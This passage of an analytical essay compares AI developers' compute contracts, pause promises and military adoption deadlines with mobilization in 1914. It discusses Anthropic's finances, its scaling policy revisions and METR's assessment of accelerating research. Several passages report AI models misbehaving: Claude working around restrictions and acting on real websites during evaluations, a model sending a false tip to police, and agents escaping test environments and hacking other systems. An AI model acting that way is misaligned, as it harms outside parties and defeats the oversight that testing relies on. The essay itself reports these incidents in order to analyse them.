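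| Supplier | Amount | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

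Leaving a cloud contract with a minimum spend would cost Anthropic the unpaid part of that minimum, less what it could recover by putting the machines to another use. This cost falls with every payment, so the contract gets easier to leave over time.

An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom and can cover up to $42 billion of the rent with notes, a form of IOU. Returning the chips would not cancel this debt. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), the notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period. Interest compounds quarterly, so $1 billion of deferred rent would grow in five years to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

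AI companies often rely on other companies to borrow the money for construction. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging, in which a separate company would buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* mentions a twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts of capacity at a Kentucky campus, which the landlord, TeraWulf, is to deliver in 2027 and 2028. In such deals, the tenant owes rent, and the owner has to use it to repay lenders. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers, which could shift more of the financial risk onto Anthropic.

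A data center becomes harder to abandon as construction proceeds. Suppose one costs $10 billion to build, but demand weakens, so that it will be worth only $8 billion when finished and nothing if left half-built. An owner who has spent $1 billion should abandon it, because finishing would cost another $9 billion. An owner who has spent $3 billion should finish, because the remaining cost is only $7 billion. The second owner is not in a commitment trap, since finishing is the better choice, even though nobody would now start a $10 billion project to get a data center worth $8 billion.

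### What a one-year halt would cost

If Anthropic had stopped training new models for the year to 30 September 2027, it would have needed less computing for research and development. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $9.7 billion on computing for that purpose and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers, so research and development took about 80 percent of the total.

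That share may be too high. Zinner puts all of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs in the same half-year at 55 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue, or about $9.0 billion. That is less than the $9.7 billion Kahn gives for research alone, though Kahn's figure may include other research expenses, such as salaries. If the total was $9.0 billion and customers accounted for $2.4 billion, the remaining $6.6 billion was 73 percent of the total.

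Applying the two shares to the $70.7 billion due over the year gives $52 billion and $57 billion of capacity that would need another use or a buyer. This assumes that all the money due is for computing, that the split between research and customers stays the same, and that the halt stops all research. The last assumption is too strong, because a company that stopped training new models could still study the safety of its existing ones.

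| Share of the price recovered by reuse or resale | Loss if 73% of capacity is spare | Loss if 80% is spare |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $5 billion | $6 billion |
| 50% | $26 billion | $28 billion |
| Nothing | $52 billion | $57 billion |

Leaving SpaceX would probably not reduce these losses much. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the earliest exit dates as early April and the end of May 2027, after which Anthropic would save about $3.1 billion a month. But only about $4.3 billion of the payments due in the year were conditional or cancellable, and four months of SpaceX capacity would cost more than that. The official total therefore seems to leave out most of those months already.

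Anthropic owes the same amount whether it trains or not, so the halt would not increase its bill. It would waste part of what the company had paid for, and it might drive away customers. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate, slightly less than the company owes for the year. If rivals with newer models took half of that annual revenue, the rest would fall about $37 billion short of what Anthropic owes, before staff costs.

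Anthropic could afford these payments for a while. Sean counts $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed a public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each and a concurrent private sale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) reports that the private sale was for $26 billion and that existing shareholders were selling about 24 million of the public shares. Anthropic therefore raised about $118 billion before fees, which together with its earlier reserves came to more than three times the payments due for the year.

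A longer slowdown would be much more dangerous. After the first year, Anthropic expects another $381 billion of obligations by the end of 2030. That is about $117 billion a year, or 1.7 times its present annual revenue, before any other expense. So the company could withstand a one-year halt under these contracts, provided that it can start growing again afterwards.

### What prepaid computing does to a decision

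A hypothetical training run is expected to earn 8 and needs computing that costs 10. Anthropic would skip the run if it still had to buy the computing. Under a take-or-pay contract, it owes the 10 either way. In this commitment trap, it goes ahead because it would lose 2 by running and 10 by stopping. If it could resell the computing for 9, it would lose only 1 by stopping, so it would stop.

Suppose the company also thinks the run is dangerous and puts the expected harm at 9. The run would then do more harm than good even if the computing were free, so the company should stop it and write off the 10. This limits how far premise 2 applies to these contracts, because a take-or-pay contract can take the price of computing out of the decision but can't make a run worthwhile when the expected harm exceeds the expected earnings.

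The limit does not hold if the company needs a new model's earnings to pay its lenders. Those earnings are then worth more to the company than their dollar amount, because without them it may be out of business next year. Its owners may also take risks that they would refuse if they did not already expect to lose their stake. Anthropic was not in that position in November 2026, but a developer with the same obligations and little cash would be.

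### How firm the contracts have proved

Anthropic can leave its compute contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, but it is easy to overstate this flexibility. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the companies' filings. In June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month, and either side could give notice after three months. By October, the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and neither side could give notice before January 2027. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay about $9.3 billion during the notice period.

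The exit also protects the supplier. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that his company, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX told regulators that it could easily find other customers or use the machines for its own AI models. Anthropic can therefore leave the contract fairly soon, but it could also lose the capacity at 90 days' notice.

OpenAI's agreements have changed too. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The two companies revised their terms again in April 2026. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a planned expansion of their data center in Abilene, Texas. Oracle's agreement with OpenAI, which press reports in 2025 valued at around $300 billion over about five years, covers much more than Abilene. The companies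 were able to drop the expansion, but abandoning a plan is much easier than leaving a signed contract.

Most of these changes made the commitments larger. Anthropic's minimum commitment with Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between its filings of 26 October and 2 November. A supplier that readily rewrites a contract to sell more may be less willing to let the customer stop buying. Frequent renegotiation in a growing market is therefore weak evidence that a company could get out of its commitments.

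The commitments for later years are more flexible. Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total in the 2 November amendment depended on conditions or could be terminated. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building. But many of these conditions release Anthropic only if a supplier can't deliver, so Anthropic couldn't use them to cancel because it had changed its mind.

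### Building early to keep rivals out

A company might want its commitments to be hard to reverse because they can deter competitors, as the economist Avinash Dixit explained in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980). Once a factory is built, it is cheap to run, so its owner will keep producing even if a competitor arrives and prices fall. A competitor who foresees this may decide not to enter.

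Suppose the price of computing is 100 minus the total amount sold. Each unit of capacity costs 30 to build and 10 to run, and a new rival must also spend 200 to enter. Each firm chooses the output that maximizes its profit, given what the other sells. For each extra unit, a firm with spare capacity considers only the running cost of 10, while a firm that still has to build the capacity considers the full 40.

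| | Established firm's sales | Rival's sales | Price | Established firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds early | 20 | 20 | 60 | 400 | 200 |
| Established firm builds 40 early, rival enters | 40 | 10 | 50 | 400 | −100 |
| Established firm builds 40 early, rival stays out | 40 | 0 | 60 | 800 | 0 |
| Both build 30 early | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 | −200 |

Building early turns the rival's expected profit of 200 into a loss of 100, so the rival stays out and the established firm earns 800 instead of 400. This works only because the capacity is hard to sell. If the firm could sell it back for the 30 it cost, running it would again mean giving up 40 a unit, so both firms would sell 20 and the rival would enter. The difficulty of backing out makes the threat believable, as with Schelling's burned bridge. The last row shows what happens when both firms build early and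 neither is deterred.

In Dixit's argument, one firm's capacity makes its rival build less. Mobilization had the opposite effect in 1914, when each country's order made its neighbors hurry to issue their own. If AI contracts worked purely by deterrence, a large commitment by one developer would slow the others.

Developers have not behaved that way, and scarcity is a likely reason. SpaceX's lawyers said its capacity would be easy to rent to someone else because of a shortage. When chips and power are short, one company's large contract leaves less for the others, which pushes them to book earlier. Amodei's remark about losing customers to competitors points to the same pressure. But the pressure doesn't force them to sign early, because a developer that waits can still rent at a higher price, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, while Germany had no such alternative in 1914.

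### Who is bound

The contracts bind suppliers and lenders at least as tightly as they bind developers. SpaceX got 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, about $5.0 billion, from one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Some suppliers also finance Anthropic. Zinner describes up to $15 billion that Amazon will provide as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones, and up to $20 billion from Google that depends partly on revenue targets. A halt could stop some of this funding just when revenue was falling. But a supplier that owns shares in its customer has a reason to renegotiate before forcing it into bankruptcy.

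The people who can order a stop are easy to identify. Anthropic states in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of those its conduct affects and its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally has the authority to elect most of the board. The directors can therefore choose a costly halt. A board can meet within days and the payments come due over years, whereas the Tsar had only hours before the mobilization telegrams left.

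In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down unilaterally, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own research. Amodei said on the day trading began that business pressure would not set the pace of development. Neither cites the cloud contracts as the obstacle to slowing down. Competition would discourage a halt even if Anthropic could leave every contract for free, though the contracts add to the pressure because Anthropic has to keep its customers to pay for them.

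Governments are not parties to these contracts. A developer that fails to pay faces its creditors in court, which does not lead toward an attack on another country. The contracts press developers to earn revenue. That pressure could contribute to a military crisis at most indirectly, if a foreign government mistook a company's building program for a state project, as some Chinese analysts did with AlphaGo.

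Governments could still become reluctant to permit a pause. EconoTimes reports that the European Central Bank estimated large technology companies' off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, and said that these can act like debt. If enough banks and pension funds depended on rent from data centers, a finance ministry might oppose a halt that a safety regulator wanted. It would do so to protect the economy, even though it had signed none of the contracts itself.

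### Pause clauses and resale

The simplest remedy would be a clause that lets the buyer suspend its minimum payments during a safety pause. None of the exits Zinner describes in the Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts covers such a pause. A workable clause might suspend the minimum for up to a year, extend the contract by the same period and require the buyer to cover the supplier's interest payments in the meantime.

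The supplier would charge more for this, but perhaps not much more. By Sean's arithmetic, the three cloud minimums average about $34 billion a year. If there were a 5 percent chance of a pause in any year, and suppliers could rent the capacity to others at half price, their expected loss would be about $850 million a year, or 2.5 percent of the contract price. If the whole industry paused at once and nobody wanted the machines, their expected loss at the same 5 percent chance would be $1.7 billion a year.

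A buyer with too few customers would be tempted to claim a safety problem to get out of its contract. The trigger for release should therefore be outside the buyer's control, such as an order from a regulator or a finding by an independent evaluator. For the same reason, developers' own promises to pause at stated capabilities would be a poor trigger. As in the game with a mediator, the prospect of release could also lead companies to commit themselves further by signing for even more capacity.

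Another remedy is to commit in stages. Under an arrangement the company calls Anthropic Direct, it secures data-center space early and waits to commit to chips until its needs are clearer. This keeps the exit cost low for longer, though the company still has to pay for the space.

Resale needs no special trigger, and in a shortage it could recover most of the price. But the most likely buyers are other AI developers. If Anthropic stopped training and gave up its SpaceX capacity, SpaceX could use the machines to train its own models, so the pause would move the work to a competitor. Anthropic could avoid this by renting the capacity only to hospitals, universities or companies that run existing models, but they would probably pay less. If the pause covered every developer, selling to a competitor would no longer undermine it, but the competitors would have machines to sell too.

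## Deployment pipelines and promises to pause

On 30 November 2026, ten days after Anthropic completed its share sale, Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). But in the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development itself "infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic is therefore keeping new models from the public while it continues to develop their successors. How much a company gives up by pausing in this way, and how much the pause slows anything down, depends on where in the deployment pipeline it falls.

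### From training to dependence

Training is the easiest stage to interrupt. The computers save a copy of the unfinished model at regular intervals, so the company can resume from the latest copy a day or a month later. The company loses time and the use of computing it has already paid for. But pausing training doesn't carry the risk the Tsar's generals feared, that an interrupted mobilization would leave the army unable to mobilize at all.

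The company then tests the model for dangerous abilities and behavior. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of it, decide whether the company's regular risk assessments are good enough to go ahead. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the same dangers, the board and the trust that elects most of its members must also approve. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

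| Stage | Who can stop it | What stopping costs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | Time and idle computing |
| Testing | The developer | Delayed revenue, and perhaps customers who go to a rival |
| Release to selected customers | The developer | A few customers have to change their plans |
| General release | The developer, or a regulator in its own market | Revenue, and products that customers have built on the model |
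| Dependence | The developer, or a customer who switches | Interrupted work, and months spent finding and testing a replacement |

Users can come to depend on a model quickly. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and so many users protested that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can't withdraw the model, because other people have copies.

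People use "pause" for three different decisions. A developer that withholds a new model gives up future revenue, but its customers keep what they have. Withdrawing a model already in use interrupts their work. Halting the research that produces the next model doesn't affect customers at first, but the company may lose its business later if rivals carry on. A halt in research also makes a later withdrawal harder on customers, because they can usually give up a model fairly easily if a better one is about to replace it.

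### What Anthropic held back in 2026

In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, to help them secure their own software, because the model was unusually good at hacking. An outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company's announcement, describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

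This was a delay of about two months. If the ability would otherwise have appeared seven months later, the public got a model of that class about five months early. The delay was still useful because it gave defenders a head start and Anthropic time to build the safeguards. It did not slow research, and a general release followed as soon as the company thought it could control misuse.

In October the company made a complete stop, though on a much smaller matter, when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The suspension didn't hurt customers or help rivals, which probably made the decision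 easier. The main drawback is that tests without the internet are less like real use.

The suspension also came late. In one case from July, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. The company had full authority to stop the tests throughout, but it couldn't act on a problem it hadn't detected.

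The November pause is broader than either of these because it covers new advanced models in general. It reduces the risk of criminals misusing them, but does much less about the risks from models Anthropic uses internally for research. If research is going twice as fast as it used to, a six-month pause leaves the company's internal models ahead of the public ones by what used to be a year's progress. Outsiders would then know less about what the newest models can do.

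### Promises that bind a developer to stop

The commitments in earlier sections make a party carry on, whereas an if-then commitment is meant to make a developer stop when it would rather continue. Both work by attaching a penalty to backing out. If continuing is worth 10 more to a company than pausing, but breaking a promise to pause would lose it trust worth 12, the company will pause. If it can rewrite the promise beforehand at a loss of only 3, it will do that and continue.

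So a promise to pause is only as strong as the cheapest way out of it. Anthropic's board can change its policy after consulting the trust, and has to publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect. The company has revised the policy eight times since 2023. These are the versions that changed the promise to pause or the tests for it:

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Anthropic promises not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. |
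| October 2024 | 2.0 | The promise stays. Full testing can wait six months instead of three. A general argument that a model is far from the danger thresholds replaces tests chosen in advance. A threshold for AI research is added. |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Anthropic splits the AI research threshold in two and drops a promise to define the tests for the next safety level ahead of time. |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Anthropic drops the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do, and adds public safety goals and regular risk reports. |
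| April 2026 | 3.1 | The research threshold now refers to faster progress in AI, not to more productive researchers. Anthropic states that it remains free to pause. |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | The threshold no longer counts cases where AI merely makes up for a slowdown from other causes. |

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February version the most significant update so far. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that safety depends on all developers together. If one paused while others continued, it said, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

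The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up because he expected to change his mind and steer toward the Sirens. Critics of the new policy think the old one was meant to bind Anthropic in the same way. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

The timing gives the critics some support. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower of its two research thresholds, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it published the rewritten policy. A rewrite on that scale must have taken longer than two weeks, so the February assessment can't have been the only cause. But companies have the strongest motive to loosen a promise when it is about to restrict what they do.

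Other AI companies have taken similar positions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* so that it could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulation.

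### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models it calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross the threshold for AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A company four months ahead could therefore delay for up to about four months. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic must delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

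If several developers make promises like the second one, all of them can keep their promises without anyone slowing down, because each is waiting for the others. Suppose a developer loses 10 by pausing alone and gains 5 if its rival pauses too. If *p* is the chance that the rival will follow, pausing first is worthwhile only when 5*p* is more than 10(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above two thirds.

The developer could also check after a month whether the rival has followed, and start again if not. If this cuts the loss from pausing alone to 1, *p* only needs to exceed one sixth. A short trial pause is therefore much easier to begin than an open-ended one. But each developer has to be able to tell whether the other has paused, which may be as hard as telling who is ahead.

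### The threshold of 10 November

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It can do so in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, which it relied on, is to observe or expect progress in AI capabilities at twice the old rate. This second way also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

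In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each used to improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean getting two years' gain in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which used to take three years.

Researchers would have to speed up much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that discovering better algorithms depends equally on researchers' work and on computing for experiments. Tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing would then require nine times as much work. Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times at the start, rising to perhaps ten by now because the easier discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

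The policy did not require Anthropic to stop when it met the threshold. Under the old policy, as Semafor describes it, the company had to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. The new policy lists things the company plans to do, including doing ambitious security research, logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for threats, and publishing risk reports that an outside expert reviews. It also recommends that a developer at this stage make a strong case that even a government could not steal its models and that malicious employees could not misuse them. Anthropic says this recommendation is for the whole industry and that it cannot commit to following it alone.

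Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the determination in an amended securities filing but no separate announcement. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". The day before, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The determination and that judgment can both be true, because the filing was about what Anthropic expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Its next public step, twenty days later, was to pause general releases.

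### METR's assessment

The best outside evidence on the threshold comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October, and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data.

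METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On the company's internal index of capabilities, improvement was 1.9 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

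A ratio of 1.4 would be well short of the threshold, so the public figures don't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. They may also understate the change, because the policy compares today's pace with progress made without significant help from AI, and AI was probably already helping a little in the earlier period. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

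Anthropic may have been slow to recognize this. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes the company's private version as stating that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against this view. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, it took 118 days to declare it, during which the doubled pace would have produced nearly eight months of progress at the old rate. METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's February risk report for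 not adequately supporting its conclusion on automated research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the evaluators found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This concern is reasonable because publishing the methods could speed up the race. But a company loses trust for breaking an if-then commitment only if outsiders can tell when its condition has been met. METR's access partly solves this problem, because its staff saw the evidence and were free to publish their main conclusions.

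### Whether Anthropic should have stopped

Amodei gives three reasons for not halting development: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are very large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also argues that a leading company can pull others toward better practices, partly because people who turn down a job at a rival can say they preferred Anthropic's safety measures. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. He proposes legislation for the whole industry, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

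Critics see a gap between these proposals and the company's conduct. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts Amodei's calls for restraint with METR's finding that development had doubled in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the labs could simply choose to stop. The November pause shows that Anthropic will hold back releases unilaterally, but his earlier view that it would not slow down by itself still seems right for research.

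Competition from rivals is a stronger argument against pausing research than against pausing a release. A company that stops research falls further behind every month, but one that only withholds a model can release it later, when it may still be among the best. This is probably why everything Anthropic held back in 2026 was a release or a way of testing. It is also why we can learn little from the pauses so far about whether a developer would halt research when doing so would set it back.

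### Deadlines for military adoption

Once a government's armed forces adopt a model, its developer no longer decides the pace of deployment alone. The US defense department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), issued in January, directs officials to arrange with suppliers for the newest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. It also gave the department 180 days to add permission for "any lawful use" to its AI contracts. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned systems.

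Thirty days is short compared with the eleven weeks METR needed to assess one company, or the two months Anthropic took to prepare a Mythos-class model for general release. But the deadline is much less rigid than those of 1914. A defense secretary can waive it with a signature, and in peacetime no enemy gains a battlefield advantage if a model arrives in the sixth week. The thirty days also start at public release, so a developer that withholds a model also delays its adoption by the armed forces, unless they negotiate earlier access.

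Anthropic sought a narrower limit on military use, asking for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

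On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

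The dispute suggests that one supplier can refuse to take part but can't do much to slow a state that has other suppliers. The evidence is limited, because Anthropic objected to two uses and was otherwise willing to keep selling. The six months allowed for the phase-out also show that depending on a supplier constrains the customer. If every capable developer had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, do without the newest models or try to force a company to comply.

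The court's reasoning may matter more in the long run. A government that sees a supplier's control over its models as a danger will want models that the supplier cannot change or switch off. Such models would protect the government from being cut off during a war, but they would also prevent the supplier from stopping a faulty system, and few others outside the chain of command could do so.

### The European brake

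A regulator can make all developers stop at once, which removes the fear of pausing alone. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, 2026) describes powers the European Commission has had since 2 August. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent of annual revenue at its third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion. The company could afford that fine more easily than losing the European market.

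These powers apply mainly to release. The Commission can keep a model from European customers, but it can't order an American company to stop training the next one in the United States, and the law does not cover military uses. It may not cover testing either. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, but some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests.

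### How the pipeline compares with mobilization

Mobilization in 1914 became harder to reverse within hours. Most of an AI deployment pipeline becomes harder to back out of over months, especially after release, when customers build the model into their work. An if-then commitment to pause is weak for a different reason, because the developer can easily rewrite it at any time. Keeping it requires almost no sacrifice while the dangerous capability is far away, and the most when the condition is met.

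Until a model is released, a few people at the company can stop the pipeline in a day. After that, the company can still switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published or handed over to an army.

Interlock is weaker in AI than it was in 1914. One company's release puts commercial pressure on its rivals, but they can wait a month without risking destruction, and Anthropic's rivals did not have to release anything when it launched Fable 5. The pressure to continue research is stronger, because a self-reinforcing lead could become impossible to catch. On this evidence, premise 4 is weak for releases and stronger for research, though competition mostly drives the research, rather than an earlier commitment.

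The deadline for military adoption could allow the AI development race to affect a military crisis. If armed forces start using each new model within a month, a race that shortens testing also means that commanders get advice from less thoroughly tested models. Armed forces could still stop using these models in a crisis if their staff could manage without them.

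## How far a comparison with 1914 can carry

Even if some AI commitments are traps, 1914 may not help predict their outcomes. Premise 5 is that the two cases are similar enough to support a forecast. Scholars have developed ways to judge such claims, mostly after seeing governments rely on bad ones.

### How to test an analogy

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed simple routines for officials who make historical comparisons. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes the main one. Officials first list what they know about the current situation, what is unclear and what they presume. Then they list the likenesses and differences between the current situation and the earlier case. May thought they should keep talking until they could name at least three of each.

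Neustadt and May meant the first list for the present situation, but 1914 needs one too, because so much about it is in dispute.

| | July 1914 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Germany had no current plan for fighting Russia alone. The Tsar stopped a general mobilization and reordered it a day later. | Some developers owe large sums for computing whether or not they use it. Some warships carry guns that can fire without a human order. |
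| Unclear | Whether Germany preferred a continental war to a settlement | Whether any state has built an automatic cyber counterattack |
| Presumed | A few more days of talks could have kept the peace. | Leaders will one day want to stop and find that they can't afford to. |

The argument from 1914 depends heavily on the presumptions in the bottom row. Neustadt and May recommended testing presumptions by asking what new evidence would change your mind. They called this Alexander's question, after a doctor who asked it before the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976. For AI, the most informative evidence would be a case in which a developer judged a model too dangerous to continue with but continued anyway because of a contract. No such case is publicly known.

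A single case also can't support much of a forecast. Suppose someone is undecided between two views. On one, rigid war plans raised the chance that a European crisis would end in general war from 5 to 20 percent. On the other, they made no difference. The war of 1914 is four times as likely on the first view, so it should raise that person's confidence in it from 50 to 80 percent. But Gavin lists several earlier crises that ended without a general war: two over Morocco, one over Bosnia, and the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913. If we count these as four crises, they bring the figure back down to 67 percent. (Germany still had an eastern plan during most of them, so they are not perfect comparisons either.)

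A comparison can influence a decision even when the evidence for it is thin. Yuen Foong Khong showed this in *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of the American decisions to escalate in Vietnam in 1965. Officials who thought of Vietnam as another Korea expected that American troops could save the South. They also chose to escalate gradually, because China had intervened in Korea and might intervene again. George Ball, an under secretary of state, kept pointing to the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu and persuaded almost nobody. Khong argued that once people have a comparison in mind, they notice the facts that fit it and interpret the ambiguous ones to match.

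The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* suggests instead that people mostly use analogies to argue for what they already want. It cites a study in which a historical analogy moved public support for a foreign policy action by about 7 percent. If people do mostly use analogies this way, better history would change fewer decisions than Khong's work implies. Either way, the 1914 comparison's wide appeal is poor evidence that it is sound.

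### Railways, cyber weapons and AI

Gavin's comparison of railways with cyber capabilities is a good model for comparisons with AI because he takes the differences as seriously as the similarities. He finds four similarities. Both technologies mainly make other forces more effective, since neither can occupy territory by itself. Both developed through civilian use, so it is hard to limit their military uses without losing some of their economic benefits. Both drew countries closer together, which did not prevent war in 1914. Both also take years to build but then speed up events, leaving leaders less time to decide.

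AI shares the last three. The first applies to a model that plans supply convoys or sorts intelligence reports, but not to a drone that finds and attacks its own targets.

The differences matter more for premise 5. The table adds AI to the ones Gavin describes.

| | Railways | Cyber tools | AI data centers | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a rival see it? | Yes | Hardly | The building, but not what it is computing | Hardly, before release |
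| Can its owner redirect it quickly? | No | Yes | The computers, but not the building | Yes |
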